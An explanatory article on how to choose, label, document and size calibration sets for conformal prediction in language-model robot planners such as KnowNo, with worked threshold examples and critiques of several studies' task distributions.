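# Choosing, labelling and renewing calibration tasks for robot planners that use conformal prediction

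## What the success guarantee promises and what it assumes

A language-model planner is software that turns an instruction in ordinary words into steps a robot can carry out. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the room, then proposes what to do next, and separate control software moves the arm or legs. Robots already work this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* plans multi-step tasks and leaves the movement to a lower-level model. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model, GPT Astra, directed a humanoid robot in a kitchen that was new to it. One person asked the robot to fetch their medicine, which was out of its view at the start.

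People leave things out of instructions, and language models often fill the gaps with confident guesses. A robot that asked its user about everything would rarely guess wrong, but it would save very little work. So the robot needs a rule for when to ask, preferably one with a known failure rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides such a rule. It takes a model's confidence in each possible answer and returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses.

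Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) brought conformal prediction to language-model planners in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Later work has kept the pattern set by their system, KnowNo. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), for instance, retrain the planner in *CoFineLLM* so that it needs less help, but calibrate it as KnowNo does. If the user sets a target error rate ε of, say, 15%, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks, with a person's help where necessary. This holds only if the calibration tasks and the tasks the robot later meets come from the same probability distribution.

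### From instruction to question

KnowNo treats each task as a scenario: an environment, an instruction and the goal the user has in mind. In a kitchen with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl, "Place the bowl in the microwave" is one scenario if the speaker means the plastic bowl and another if they mean the metal one. The instruction is the robot's only information about the goal. The scenario distribution gives the probability of each kind of scenario. Ren and colleagues require only that someone can draw independent samples from this distribution, so nobody has to write the probabilities down.

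In each scenario, the planner receives a prompt containing a text description of what the robot observes, the instruction, and a few examples of possible steps from other scenarios. It then writes four different candidate next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and letters them A to E. It gives this list back to the planner as a multiple-choice question to be answered with a single letter. The probability the planner assigns to each letter is its confidence in that step.

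The method uses the probabilities of letters rather than whole sentences because a language model gives longer sentences lower probabilities, whatever their merit. Ren and colleagues tried calibrating on sentence probabilities in simulation. In the setting where the candidate steps varied most in length, the robot asked for help in every scenario, compared with 79% when it used letters.

Calibration comes before the robot goes to work. Someone draws N scenarios, runs the planner on each, and records the label, which is the correct next step given what the user really wanted. (If all four written steps are wrong, the label is "not listed".) Each scenario in this calibration set then receives a nonconformity score:

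score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct step

A score near 0 means that the model backed the correct step strongly. A score near 1 means that it gave the correct step almost no weight. KnowNo sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold, q̂. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".

In use, the planner again produces five options with a confidence for each. The prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot presents the set to a person, who picks the correct step, or halts the robot if that step is missing. A person who picks "not listed" supplies the step themselves.

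### A worked example

Suppose that ten calibration scenarios gave these (invented) scores, already in order:

0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.31, 0.42, 0.62, 0.85

The user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then (10 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth score is 0.62. An option therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.38 to stay in the prediction set. The user asks the robot to place the bowl in the microwave while both bowls are on the counter.

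| Candidate step | Confidence | Score if correct | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | 0.59 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 | 0.98 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had assigned 0.93 to that step, only one option would have remained and the robot would have taken that step without asking.

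Suppose the model had put 0.90 on the metal bowl and 0.05 on the plastic one. The prediction set would contain only the metal bowl, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking a question. The guarantee allows this because it only limits how often the correct step is missing from the set, and with ε at 20% that can be one scenario in five. These failures include both harmless halts and confident wrong actions, which count equally toward ε.

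High and low values of ε can also have odd effects. At 30%, the rank falls to 8 and the threshold to 0.42, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.58. None of the five options in the table reaches that, so the set is empty and the robot turns to the user, who can only halt it. At 5%, the rank is 11, but there are only ten scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that the threshold is then infinite, so every option stays in the set. The robot asks every time, and the guarantee holds trivially.

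### Why the rank is enough

The guarantee assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Someone who knew the values but not their order would have to treat all orders as equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

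If an engineer shuffles 401 cards, each describing a scenario from one home, then calibrates a robot's planner on the first 400 and tests it on the last, the last card differs from the others only in its place. That is no longer true if the engineer invents the 400 calibration scenarios at a desk and the test scenario is a real request from a kitchen.

The proof that exchangeability suffices is short. Angelopoulos and Bates give it in roughly this form, for scores without ties:

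1. Take the N calibration scenarios and the new scenario together, and score all of them by the same fixed procedure. The new scenario has a score too, although the robot cannot compute it without knowing the correct step. Exchangeable scenarios yield exchangeable scores.
2. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, and the chance that its rank is k or lower is k/(N + 1).
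3. The correct step is in the prediction set exactly when the new score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, this happens exactly when the new score has rank k or lower among all N + 1.
4. With k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, the chance is at least 1 − ε.

In the example, the chance is 9/11, or about 82%. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new scenario's own place in the ranking, and it matters when there are few scores. Taking the eighth of ten scores as the 80% point would give coverage (the share of scenarios in which the prediction set contains the correct step) of 8/11, or about 73%. With 400 scores and ε at 15%, the correction only moves the threshold from the 340th score to the 341st. Wang and colleagues write the rule without the "+ 1", which makes little difference at that size. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. Without ties,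 coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1).

The same rule can also be read as a test for outliers. Suppose the metal bowl is correct. Its score would be 0.59, and two of the ten calibration scores are higher. With the new score included, three of the eleven scores, or 27%, are at least that high. This is above ε, so the option stays. Putting the plastic bowl next to the microwave would score 0.94, higher than all ten calibration scores. That gives one in eleven, or 9%, so the option is removed. Statisticians call this a permutation test. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that its validity requires only that the data be exchangeable.

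### The model may be wrong, the sample may not

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model's confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates take the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The guarantee would still hold, but the prediction sets would be useless because they would amount to random selections of options, large enough to contain the correct one as often as promised.

Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they swapped the language model in a comparison run without the physical robot. Their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, planned correctly in 87% of trials in a kitchen task with a target of 85%, and needed help in 67%. The older GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards the letters D and E and against A and B. After calibration it also planned correctly 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios. On average, a bad model therefore takes more of the user's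 time but doesn't make the planner less reliable. It can still fail in single cases. *Introspective Planning*, a 2024 paper on improving the planner's reasoning before calibration, shows KnowNo asking needlessly in one scenario and overstepping in another.

Using the model's confidences without calibrating them works less well. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a rule that has no guarantee, which adds options, from the most confident down, until their confidences sum to 1 − ε. When they tuned this rule to match KnowNo's planning success in the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 81% of trials, compared with 67% under KnowNo.

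The guarantee assumes that the scoring procedure, including the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt, is chosen without looking at the calibration set and then stays fixed. If an engineer tries two prompts on the 400 calibration scenarios, keeps the one with fewer errors and computes the threshold from the same 400, the chosen prompt will suit those scenarios a little better than new ones, and step 1 of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a version of this mistake as an exercise. Tuning on separate scenarios avoids it.

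The sampling of scenarios leaves no such room for error, because step 2 depends on it entirely. In one of KnowNo's kitchen scenarios, the user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the language model towards top drawers. Their scenario distribution made the top and middle drawers equally likely for such requests, so the calibration scores reflected the effect of the bias at that frequency. In a household that always keeps its soda in the middle drawer, the same robot with the same threshold would get this request wrong every time.

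### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee is marginal because the rank argument averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the next scenario. But people usually calibrate a robot with one set of scenarios and keep the resulting threshold for a long time. If those scenarios were unusually easy, the threshold keeps too much out of the prediction set, and true coverage stays below 1 − ε until the threshold is replaced. Repeating the calibration with fresh scenarios would give somewhat different coverage each time, and only the average coverage over these repetitions has to reach 1 − ε.

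Ren and colleagues therefore rely on a dataset-conditional guarantee, which holds for the calibration set actually drawn, except with a small probability δ. To obtain it, they compute the threshold for an error rate somewhat lower than the user requested, using a Beta distribution to set the margin. With 400 scenarios they set δ to 0.01, so about one calibration set in a hundred may give a higher error rate than requested. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this stronger guarantee requires the scenarios to be independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough, because the proportions observed in the calibration scores need not settle near their true values as N grows.

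KnowNo's first proposition gives the success guarantee for single-step tasks. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least 1 − ε of new scenarios from the same distribution. This guarantee does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. The proposition also states that the prediction sets are as small as possible on average if those confidences equal the true probabilities.

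Both guarantees still average over scenarios, so they can hold even if the robot does badly on one kind of request. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people that also applies to two kinds of request. Suppose that 90% of requests are plain and 10% are ambiguous, and that the prediction set always contains the correct step for the plain ones and never for the ambiguous ones. Coverage is then 90%, which meets a 90% target. If the user's habits change so that 30% of requests are ambiguous, coverage drops to 70%, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

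### Plans of several steps

Most errands take more than one step, and the steps within an errand are not exchangeable because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at step two. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans instead of single steps. Each data point is a complete sequence of situations with the correct step for each, and its score is one minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. If the model gave the three correct steps of a plan confidences of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.80, the plan scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The rank rule then yields one threshold, which the robot applies at every step.

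Calibrating on the lowest confidence in each plan works because that confidence meets the threshold exactly when all the others do. The robot can build its prediction sets one step at a time, without seeing ahead, and the sets will still contain every correct step of the plan with probability at least 1 − ε. Calibrating single steps would give a much weaker guarantee. If each of five steps had 85% coverage and the misses were independent, all five sets would contain the correct step in only 44% of plans.

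The calibration plans describe situations that arise after correct steps, but a robot at work can make a mistake and end up in a situation the calibration set never covered. Ren and colleagues address this problem case by case. If the prediction set contains only the correct step, the robot takes it. If the set contains the correct step among others, the person picks it. In both cases, the next situation is of the kind that calibration covered. If the set lacks the correct step, the plan already counts as one of the failures that ε allows, and later mistakes cannot add to the count. KnowNo's second proposition therefore extends the guarantee to whole plans. In a test with a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's tastes, the target was 75% and the robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials. It needed help in 58% of the steps and 92% of the trials. Without help, it planned correctly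 in 41% of trials.

Each plan counts as one calibration data point, so 400 plans of five steps make 400 data points, not 2,000. Wang and colleagues explicitly include the length of the plan in the scenario, along with the mission, the robot's skills and the environment. A longer plan has more chances to include a low-confidence step, so calibrating a robot on three-step errands gives no guarantee for ten-step ones.

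Sometimes several steps are acceptable, such as when the user wants a soda and either of two cans would do. The label is then the acceptable step with the highest confidence. In use, the robot lists its options from highest to lowest confidence and the person picks the first acceptable one, which preserves the guarantee.

### Truthful answers and working grippers

Coverage leads to completed tasks only under a few more assumptions, including that the person answers the robot's questions truthfully and correctly. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) call this reliance a weakness of KnowNo, since people hesitate or make mistakes when a question depends on features they don't easily recall. Their own questions, designed to be easy to answer, identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test on 120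 scenes.

The text that the model reads must also mention the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it has chosen. In the kitchen trials, the robot's physical skills worked about 86% of the time. KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of those trials but finished the task in only 76%, so it met the 85% target for plans but not for completed tasks. Such problems will show up in a log of dropped objects and mistaken answers. A calibration set from the wrong scenario distribution is harder to spot, because it still produces a threshold between 0 and 1 that looks normal.

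## Where calibration tasks come from

Developers have to define the right scenario distribution before they can draw calibration tasks from it. For a robot in one home, the distribution covers what may be in the room, what the user may say and mean by it, and how often each combination comes up. Developers can sample from a log of real requests if they have one. Otherwise, they have to write a generator, a program that invents scenarios, and run it a few hundred times.

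Tasks sampled from a generator are independent and come from one distribution, so they meet the conditions of the conformal prediction proof exactly. The resulting guarantee covers new tasks from the same generator. It extends to someone's kitchen only to the extent that the generated tasks resemble the tasks in that kitchen. The resemblance depends on many small choices, some of which developers make just to get an experiment to run.

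### Filling in a template

The simplest generator fills the gaps in a sentence template at random. Ren and colleagues used one for KnowNo's simulated tabletop, where a robot arm faces three blocks and three bowls. Their template has gaps for the verb (put, place or move), a quantity or colour (ten choices), the object (block or bowl), the position (five choices), and the colour (three choices) and type (two choices) of a second object. Every choice is equally likely. Read literally, the template yields 3 × 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 goals, including one to put the red block on the red block.

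The generator then turns the goal into a vaguer instruction, in a way that depends on the experiment. For attribute ambiguity, a block becomes a "cube" or a "square object" and a bowl becomes a "receptacle". For numeric ambiguity, two or three blocks become "a few" or "a handful of" blocks. For spatial ambiguity, "to the left of" becomes "near" or "next to", although the user still wants the block on the left.

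Ren and colleagues calibrated and tested their planner separately on each kind of ambiguity. With the same language model and target error rate (15%), the robot asked for help in 18% of the attribute scenarios, 69% of the spatial ones and 79% of the numeric ones. A help rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used.

Templates take almost no effort to use, their weights are explicit, and anyone can rerun them to generate new test tasks. But they leave out any description that nobody thought to include as a way to fill a gap, such as "the mug my sister gave me".

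A description of tasks as "equally likely" needs to specify whether that means goals or wordings. The sample code that Ren and colleagues published picks a goal first and then one of the wordings listed for that goal. If one goal has three wordings and another has six, this method gives each goal half of the draws, while picking from a single list of all nine wordings gives the second goal two thirds. The two methods would produce different calibration sets and possibly different thresholds.

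### Toy foods, an office kitchen and two arms

In KnowNo's food-sorting experiment, the scenarios came from 28 toy foods. Ren and colleagues invented one user who likes 14 of them, such as corn and eggs, and dislikes the other 14, such as pizza and donuts. The prompt lists ten of these preferences, and the planner has to guess the other 18. Each scenario puts three foods on the table, and the robot has to sort them onto two plates.

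The three foods are always a mix of liked and disliked ones. Of the 3,276 possible sets of three, this rule leaves out the 728 in which the user likes everything or nothing. A further rule came from the robot's eyesight. The object detector had trouble telling some dark-coloured foods apart, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues changed the generator to keep such foods off the same table. The invented user likes peanut butter and dislikes meat patties, so confusing the two would have put food on the wrong plate. (They also stuck clear tape on some toys, including the donut and the waffle, to give the suction gripper a smooth surface.)

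Leaving out foods that the detector might confuse was reasonable in a test of the planner, because KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text description names the right objects. But the promised success rate then applies only to tables without such foods, and real users' tables may include them.

In the office kitchen, the generator places three objects from a list of 18 on a counter, near drawers, bins, a microwave and a portable stove. It then draws one of seven types of instruction with equal probability. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions for the two types they call creative.

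| Type of instruction | Example | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Bring me a Coke" | the Coke |
| Plain, creative | "I want a healthy fruit to munch on" | the apple |
| Several right answers | "Bring me a cola" | Coke or Pepsi |
| Several right answers, creative | "Bring me something with a kick" | RedBull or jalapeño chips |
| Unclear place or object | "Put the Coke in the drawer" | one particular drawer |
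| Potentially unsafe | "Place the bowl on the stove, please" | the metal bowl, not the plastic one |
| Pronoun puzzle | "I don't want to use it for cleaning any more" | the sponge thrown away, not the chips |

Each of the seven types makes up about 57 of the 400 calibration scenarios. A real household is unlikely to have one request in seven that could melt a bowl and another one in seven that contains an ambiguous pronoun. Equal weights are useful in an experiment because every type appears often enough to study, but they also affect what the guarantee means. One seventh is 14.3%, slightly less than the 15% failure rate that the target allows, so the robot could get every potentially unsafe request wrong and still meet the target if it got everything else right.

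Weights can also make a robot too cautious. Ren and colleagues built a distribution of tasks for a two-armed robot and describe every instruction in it as ambiguous, usually because the user hasn't said which arm to use or where they are standing, although one of the eight instruction templates does name the left arm. With a 15% target error rate, the robot planned correctly in 84% of scenarios and asked for help in 92%. Difficult scenarios like these lead to a high threshold and large prediction sets. If the owner of such a robot usually gave clear instructions, the robot would probably exceed its success target but ask many unnecessary questions. If a developer calibrated the robot on clear instructions and users then gave ambiguous ones, it would ask too few questions and fail more often than promised.

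### Simulators and scanned buildings

A procedural simulator generates an environment from rules and can simulate what happens in it. This makes it useful for multi-step plans, where each calibration scenario must include the situation that follows each correct action. It can supply a practically unlimited number of scenarios, and it always tracks the location of every object.

In KnowNo's simulated tabletop, the detector recognised the few types of object without trouble and the arm never failed to pick one up. Real rooms have bad light, half-hidden objects and objects the detector has no label for, all of which change the text given to the language model. If the simulator's descriptions are cleaner than those the robot will produce in deployment, the calibration scores may well be too low.

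Three-dimensional scans of real buildings capture how furniture is actually arranged, so nobody has to guess how often a nightstand stands next to a bed. But a scan records a single moment, usually without the people, and it contains no requests, so someone still has to add the tasks.

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CovNav*, did this with a language model. Their robot searches unfamiliar buildings for an object such as a bed. When it sees something else on the way, it asks a small on-board model whether the target is likely to be near that object in the same room. If the prediction set contains only "yes" or only "no", the robot accepts the answer. Otherwise, it uses extra computing time to have the same model reason at length, instead of asking a person for help.

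They built the calibration set for these yes-or-no questions as follows:

1. They sampled 50 viewpoints for each of four room types (bedroom, living room, kitchen and bathroom) from Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings.
2. GPT-5 listed the objects visible from each viewpoint, and people screened the lists.
3. They kept only objects that appeared in more than 10 of the 50 descriptions for a room type. This removed GPT-5's inventions, along with anything rare.
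4. They paired up the remaining objects. Two objects typical of the same room, such as a bed and a nightstand, got the label "yes". Two objects from different rooms, such as a bed and a toilet, got "no".

Wu and colleagues reasonably argue that annotation by hand doesn't scale and that scanning real places yields too little data. Their procedure gave them 1,200 labelled questions with little manual work, but these differ from the questions the robot faces in use. By their description, the robot looks up pairs of common objects in a table that GPT-5 filled in beforehand, covering 80 everyday categories. It consults the small model only about pairs missing from the table. The robot should therefore never apply the conformal rule to a question about a bed and a toilet, although that is one of their example calibration questions. The robot mostly applies the rule to rarer objects, which step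 3 removed from the calibration set.

The mix of answers differs too. Wu and colleagues describe their set as balanced between "yes" and "no", while a robot crossing a house with several rooms probably passes more objects for which the answer is "no". The questions also overlap heavily. Thirty-six objects form 1,260 ordered pairs, so 1,200 questions may come from only a few dozen objects, and a model that handles lamps poorly will do poorly on many of the questions.

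CovNav still slightly outperformed earlier methods, finding its target in 77.9% of episodes on one of the standard test collections, compared with 76.2% for the best of them. These figures measure the success of whole searches, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often the prediction set contained the right answer. They also set the target error rate to 50%, which is no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Their system uses conformal prediction as an adjustable switch between fast and slow reasoning, and the calibration set gives no real assurance about individual answers.

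### Scenarios written by a language model

A language model can write the whole scenario, including the request. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 kitchen tasks produced this way, starting from a handmade list of more than 750 foods and kitchen items, grouped by similarity. For each of 1,000 scenes, a program picked two to five groups of food and two to five groups of kitchen items, with at least three items from each. Mistral wrote a clear task for the scene, ChatGPT turned it into an ambiguous one, and three people checked the results against written guidelines. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it "into a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "into a mug" in the ambiguous one.

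AmbiK's tasks are much more varied than tasks generated from a template. They often require several steps and have at least a dozen objects in the scene, while KnowNo's kitchen tasks take one step and have three or four objects. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that KnowNo got good results partly because its tasks are simple and uniform. When they ran KnowNo on its own 300 kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79% and asked for help in 80%. It did much worse on AmbiK, though they caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

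A varied set of tasks can still be unrealistic. Exactly half of AmbiK's tasks are ambiguous, as are half of the 100 tasks that Ivanova and colleagues used for calibration. In KnowNo's kitchen data, they count 170 ambiguous tasks out of 300. According to figures they cite, requests for clarification make up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. Those figures don't measure ambiguity directly, since people resolve much of it without asking, but 50% still seems far too high for a typical home.

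The wording probably also differs from how people would speak to a robot. AmbiK's clear instructions average 26 words and its ambiguous ones 21, while many people would just say "coffee, please". All the tasks are in English, and none includes any earlier conversation. If a user has just asked for the ceramic cup and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", a person would know which cup they meant. In AmbiK, that request counts as ambiguous whenever there are several cups.

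Calibrators have to choose what counts as ambiguous. Derner (2026) reused some of AmbiK's pairs in *CATWAY*, a system that decides whether a robot should carry out, question or refuse an instruction, but dropped those in which the user could have meant any of several interchangeable pieces of tableware. A sensible assistant would take one without asking. If a calibrator keeps such pairs and labels only one plate as correct, the robot will end up asking which plate to use.

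Generated text is most useful for filling gaps in a distribution that someone has already described. If a household's log shows that 5% of requests involve the oven, a language model can write 20 varied oven requests for a set of 400, but it can't estimate that percentage without data from the household.

### Collecting tasks with the user at home

For real deployment, Ren and colleagues "envision that a robot can interact with an end-user" at home and build its calibration set from those interactions, in which the user reveals what they want. Their own experiments used task generators. In principle, collecting tasks at home solves the main problem, because the objects, phrasing and task frequencies are those of the person the guarantee is meant for.

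For single-step tasks, a robot can collect labelled calibration scenarios while it already does some work. Until it has enough scenarios, it asks the user about every request anyway, and each answer tells it the correct step. At 20 requests a day, collecting 400 scenarios takes 20 days. The labelling itself takes only hours, so the main drawback is the wait, during which the user has to put up with constant questions.

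The correct way to choose calibration tasks is to take a simple random sample of everything the user said. Asking the user to invent 400 requests would be faster, but people tend to offer memorable examples, and few would list "bring me some water" as often as they say it. Keeping only the interesting requests from a log, or only those that were difficult for the robot, causes the same problem. Keeping only the difficult ones would also raise the threshold and lead to needless questions later.

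Real requests also come in bunches. A dinner party might produce 30 requests about glasses in one evening, and a developer who treats them as independent draws will overestimate how much information they provide. Spreading the sample over more days reduces this problem and the risk that the collection period is unusual, for example because the children were away.

A harder problem is that users adapt to the robot. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, a 2025 paper on robots that move among obstacles, assumes that the obstacles' paths don't depend on what the robot does. It calls this a common assumption in robot planning and notes that it prevents distribution shift. For a household robot, the equivalent assumption is that its questions don't change how people talk to it, which seems unlikely. After a few weeks of answering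 "which mug?", many users will start to name the mug. Their requests would then be clearer than those in the calibration set, and the main effect would be that the robot asks more questions than it needs to. The reverse could also happen once the robot stops asking about everything. Users who find that it usually guesses right may become vaguer, which can push the failure rate above the target.

No source is best in every respect. A developer could reasonably start with a generator to test the software, use a language model to widen the range of wordings, and then calibrate on logged requests before guaranteeing anything to a particular user. Until then, the developer could honestly offer a guarantee only for tasks from the generator.

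### Keeping other examples out of the calibration set

Developers use example tasks for purposes other than calibration. They put some in the prompt and use others to choose between prompts, and some planners look up similar past tasks while they work. None of these tasks should be in the calibration set, since the planner would do better on them than on new ones.

*Introspective Planning* gives its planner a knowledge base of tasks with their correct options and a language model's explanation of why those options are correct. When a new instruction arrives, the planner finds the three most similar stored instructions and reads them with their answers and explanations before assigning its confidences.

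Suppose an engineer calibrated this planner on the same tasks that fill the knowledge base. The most similar stored instruction would be the calibration instruction itself, so the planner would read the correct answer just before giving its own. Nearly all scores would be close to 0. With a threshold of 0.05, an option would need a confidence of at least 0.95 to stay in the prediction set. On a new request, the planner would have no answer to copy. It might give the correct step a confidence of 0.93, and the prediction set would then exclude that step.

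*Introspective Planning* doesn't make clear how it divided its data. One passage describes a single "calibration or training dataset" of 400 examples, plus 200 for testing, while another gives the knowledge base and the calibration set 400 tasks each. The paper should have stated whether these are different tasks, though the results suggest that the planner did not simply look up its own calibration answers. With a target of 85%, it succeeded in 83% to 87.5% of the test tasks, depending on the language model and the dataset. With 200 test tasks, chance alone often moves the result by two or three percentage points, whereas calibrating on copied answers should have left the success rate much further below the target.

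Keeping the knowledge base separate from the calibration set need not require many extra labelled tasks. In the paper's tests with GPT-3.5, around 100 stored tasks gave satisfactory results, and going beyond 200 brought little or no further gain. Someone with 400 labelled tasks could therefore put 100 in the knowledge base and keep 300 for calibration.

Calibration tasks can also nearly duplicate tasks in the knowledge base. If a generator has 1,800 equally likely goals and the knowledge base holds 400 random draws, about one new draw in five will match a stored goal. The guarantee still holds for tasks from the generator, because test tasks match stored goals as often as calibration tasks do. In a real home, requests would match much less often, so the calibration scores would be too low.

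Derner guards against this kind of overlap between calibration and testing by grouping matched pairs, items from the same source row and near-duplicate texts, and keeping each group on one side of the split. Derner also points out that a threshold calculated from the same items used to fit the confidence estimate is not "split conformal", the kind of calibration KnowNo uses.

Derner's split would not suit a conformal planner in one respect, though. Derner had already seen some of the household items while developing the questions for the language model, and put every group containing such an item, 93 items in total, into the calibration split of 432. This protects the test results, and CATWAY has no coverage guarantee. But in a conformal calibration, those items could make the scores look better than they should. They belong in a separate development set, used for neither the threshold nor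 the test.

### What a calibrator should publish

Readers cannot tell from a threshold which tasks were used to set it, so whoever calibrates the planner should publish a description of the scenario distribution with it. Half a page is enough. The table gives example descriptions for KnowNo's toy foods and for an invented household robot.

| Item | KnowNo's toy foods | A robot in one household (invented) |
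|---|---|---|
| Population | Tables with three of 28 toy foods, to be sorted for one simulated user | Spoken single-step requests from two adults, in their kitchen and living room |
| Weights | Foods drawn uniformly from the liked and disliked groups, always a mix of both | Every logged request equally likely to enter the sample |
| Exclusions | Foods the detector confuses, such as peanut butter and meat patty | Requests from visitors; 14 recordings that broke off |
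| Sampling unit | One table with its whole plan | One request; repeats within ten minutes count once |
| Date | 2023 paper, with PaLM-2L as the planner's model | 2–29 November 2026, with the versions of the model and prompt |

The population entry should also explain what the planner is given to read. Derner specifies two of the test settings, a production cell and a delivery robot, in writing and states that the listed objects and capabilities are the only ones. The household scenes list only the objects in view. A request for an unlisted object therefore cannot be fulfilled in the production cell, but in the household the object may be in a cupboard.

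Publishing the code that draws the scenarios helps specify the weights, because prose descriptions are easy to get wrong. The main text of the KnowNo paper gives the colours of the blocks and bowls as green, yellow and blue. The appendix gives them as red, yellow and green, but also lists "cyan" and "navy" as vague words for blue. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results, but nobody could rebuild the exact distribution from the text alone.

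Exclusions need a reason, a count and a plan for what the robot does when it meets an excluded case. A household robot could recognise a visitor's voice and ask about every request from that person. KnowNo's excluded foods are harder to handle, because the robot would need to notice peanut butter next to a meat patty using the same detector that confuses the two. Calibrators should also choose the exclusions before they see how the planner performs, or they may remove the tasks it does badly on. Derner made every exclusion before collecting the models' answers, and lists for each source how many items were available, how many were excluded and why.

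The sampling unit determines how much independent information a calibration set contains. Derner's household test split has 441 items but only 270 groups, and the statistical tests treat the group as the unit. Similarly, 400 requests from 40 homes are not 400 independent draws if the guarantee is meant for a new home, because requests from one family involve the same cupboards and habits.

The date matters because households and models change. Derner collected all answers on 13 and 14 November 2026, using providers' model names that have no dated versions. If a provider later uses the same name for a different model, the date is the only sign that the threshold was calibrated on the old one.

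## How many calibration tasks are enough

The number of calibration tasks a planner needs depends on the target error rate ε and on how sure the user wants to be. Six tasks are enough to guarantee 85% success on average over many calibrations. Guaranteeing it for the one calibration set a robot will actually use, with at most a 1% risk of being wrong, takes at least 29. Using more than 29 tasks doesn't strengthen the guarantee, but it lets the robot meet it while asking fewer questions.

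### The smallest usable set

The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, so the calibration set must contain at least that many scores. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, state this condition for S-ATLAS, their planner for teams of robots. It simplifies to

N + 1 ≥ 1/ε

The minimum is 6 tasks for an error rate of 15%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer tasks, the robot asks about everything. *Explore until Confident* (2024), whose robot explores a scene to answer questions about it, uses the same rank formula, so the same minimum applies.

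A whole S-ATLAS mission counts as one task, as a whole plan does in KnowNo, so a mission in which three robots take five steps each has 15 decisions to label but gives only one score.

With six calibration tasks and ε at 15%, the threshold is the highest of the six scores, and coverage averages 6/7, or 86%. This satisfies the marginal guarantee, but coverage varies widely between calibration sets. It is below 85% for 38% of sets and below 46% for 1% of them.

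### How coverage varies from one set to the next

The spread follows a known formula that does not depend on the robot or the language model, because it can be derived from task percentiles alone. A task's percentile is the share of all tasks in the scenario distribution that score no higher than it does. If there are no ties, the percentile of a randomly drawn task is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When a calibration task's score becomes the threshold, that task's percentile is the true coverage.

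Anyone can therefore simulate a calibration with 400 tasks by drawing 400 random numbers between 0 and 1 and taking the 341st lowest, which is the rank for ε = 15%. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result varies by chance.

Mathematically, the result follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the law to Vladimir Vovk:

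coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

The brackets mean "round down", and ε̂ is the error level the calibrator uses in the rank formula. This level can be lower than the ε promised to the user. The threshold is the v-th highest score, and average coverage is 1 − v/(N + 1).

With N = 400 and ε̂ = ε = 0.15, v is 60. Coverage then averages 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Just under half of all calibration sets give less than 85% coverage. One in a hundred gives less than about 81%, so the robot fails on more than about 19% of tasks when its user accepted 15%.

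To limit this risk to δ = 0.01, the calibrator chooses the largest v at which no more than 1% of sets fall below 85%. This is 44, because the share is already 1.3% at v = 45. The error level ε̂ must therefore drop from 0.15 to about 0.11, which moves the threshold from the 341st score to the 357th. The calibrator can check this in most spreadsheets by using BETA.INV to calculate the 1% point of Beta(357, 44), which is about 0.851.

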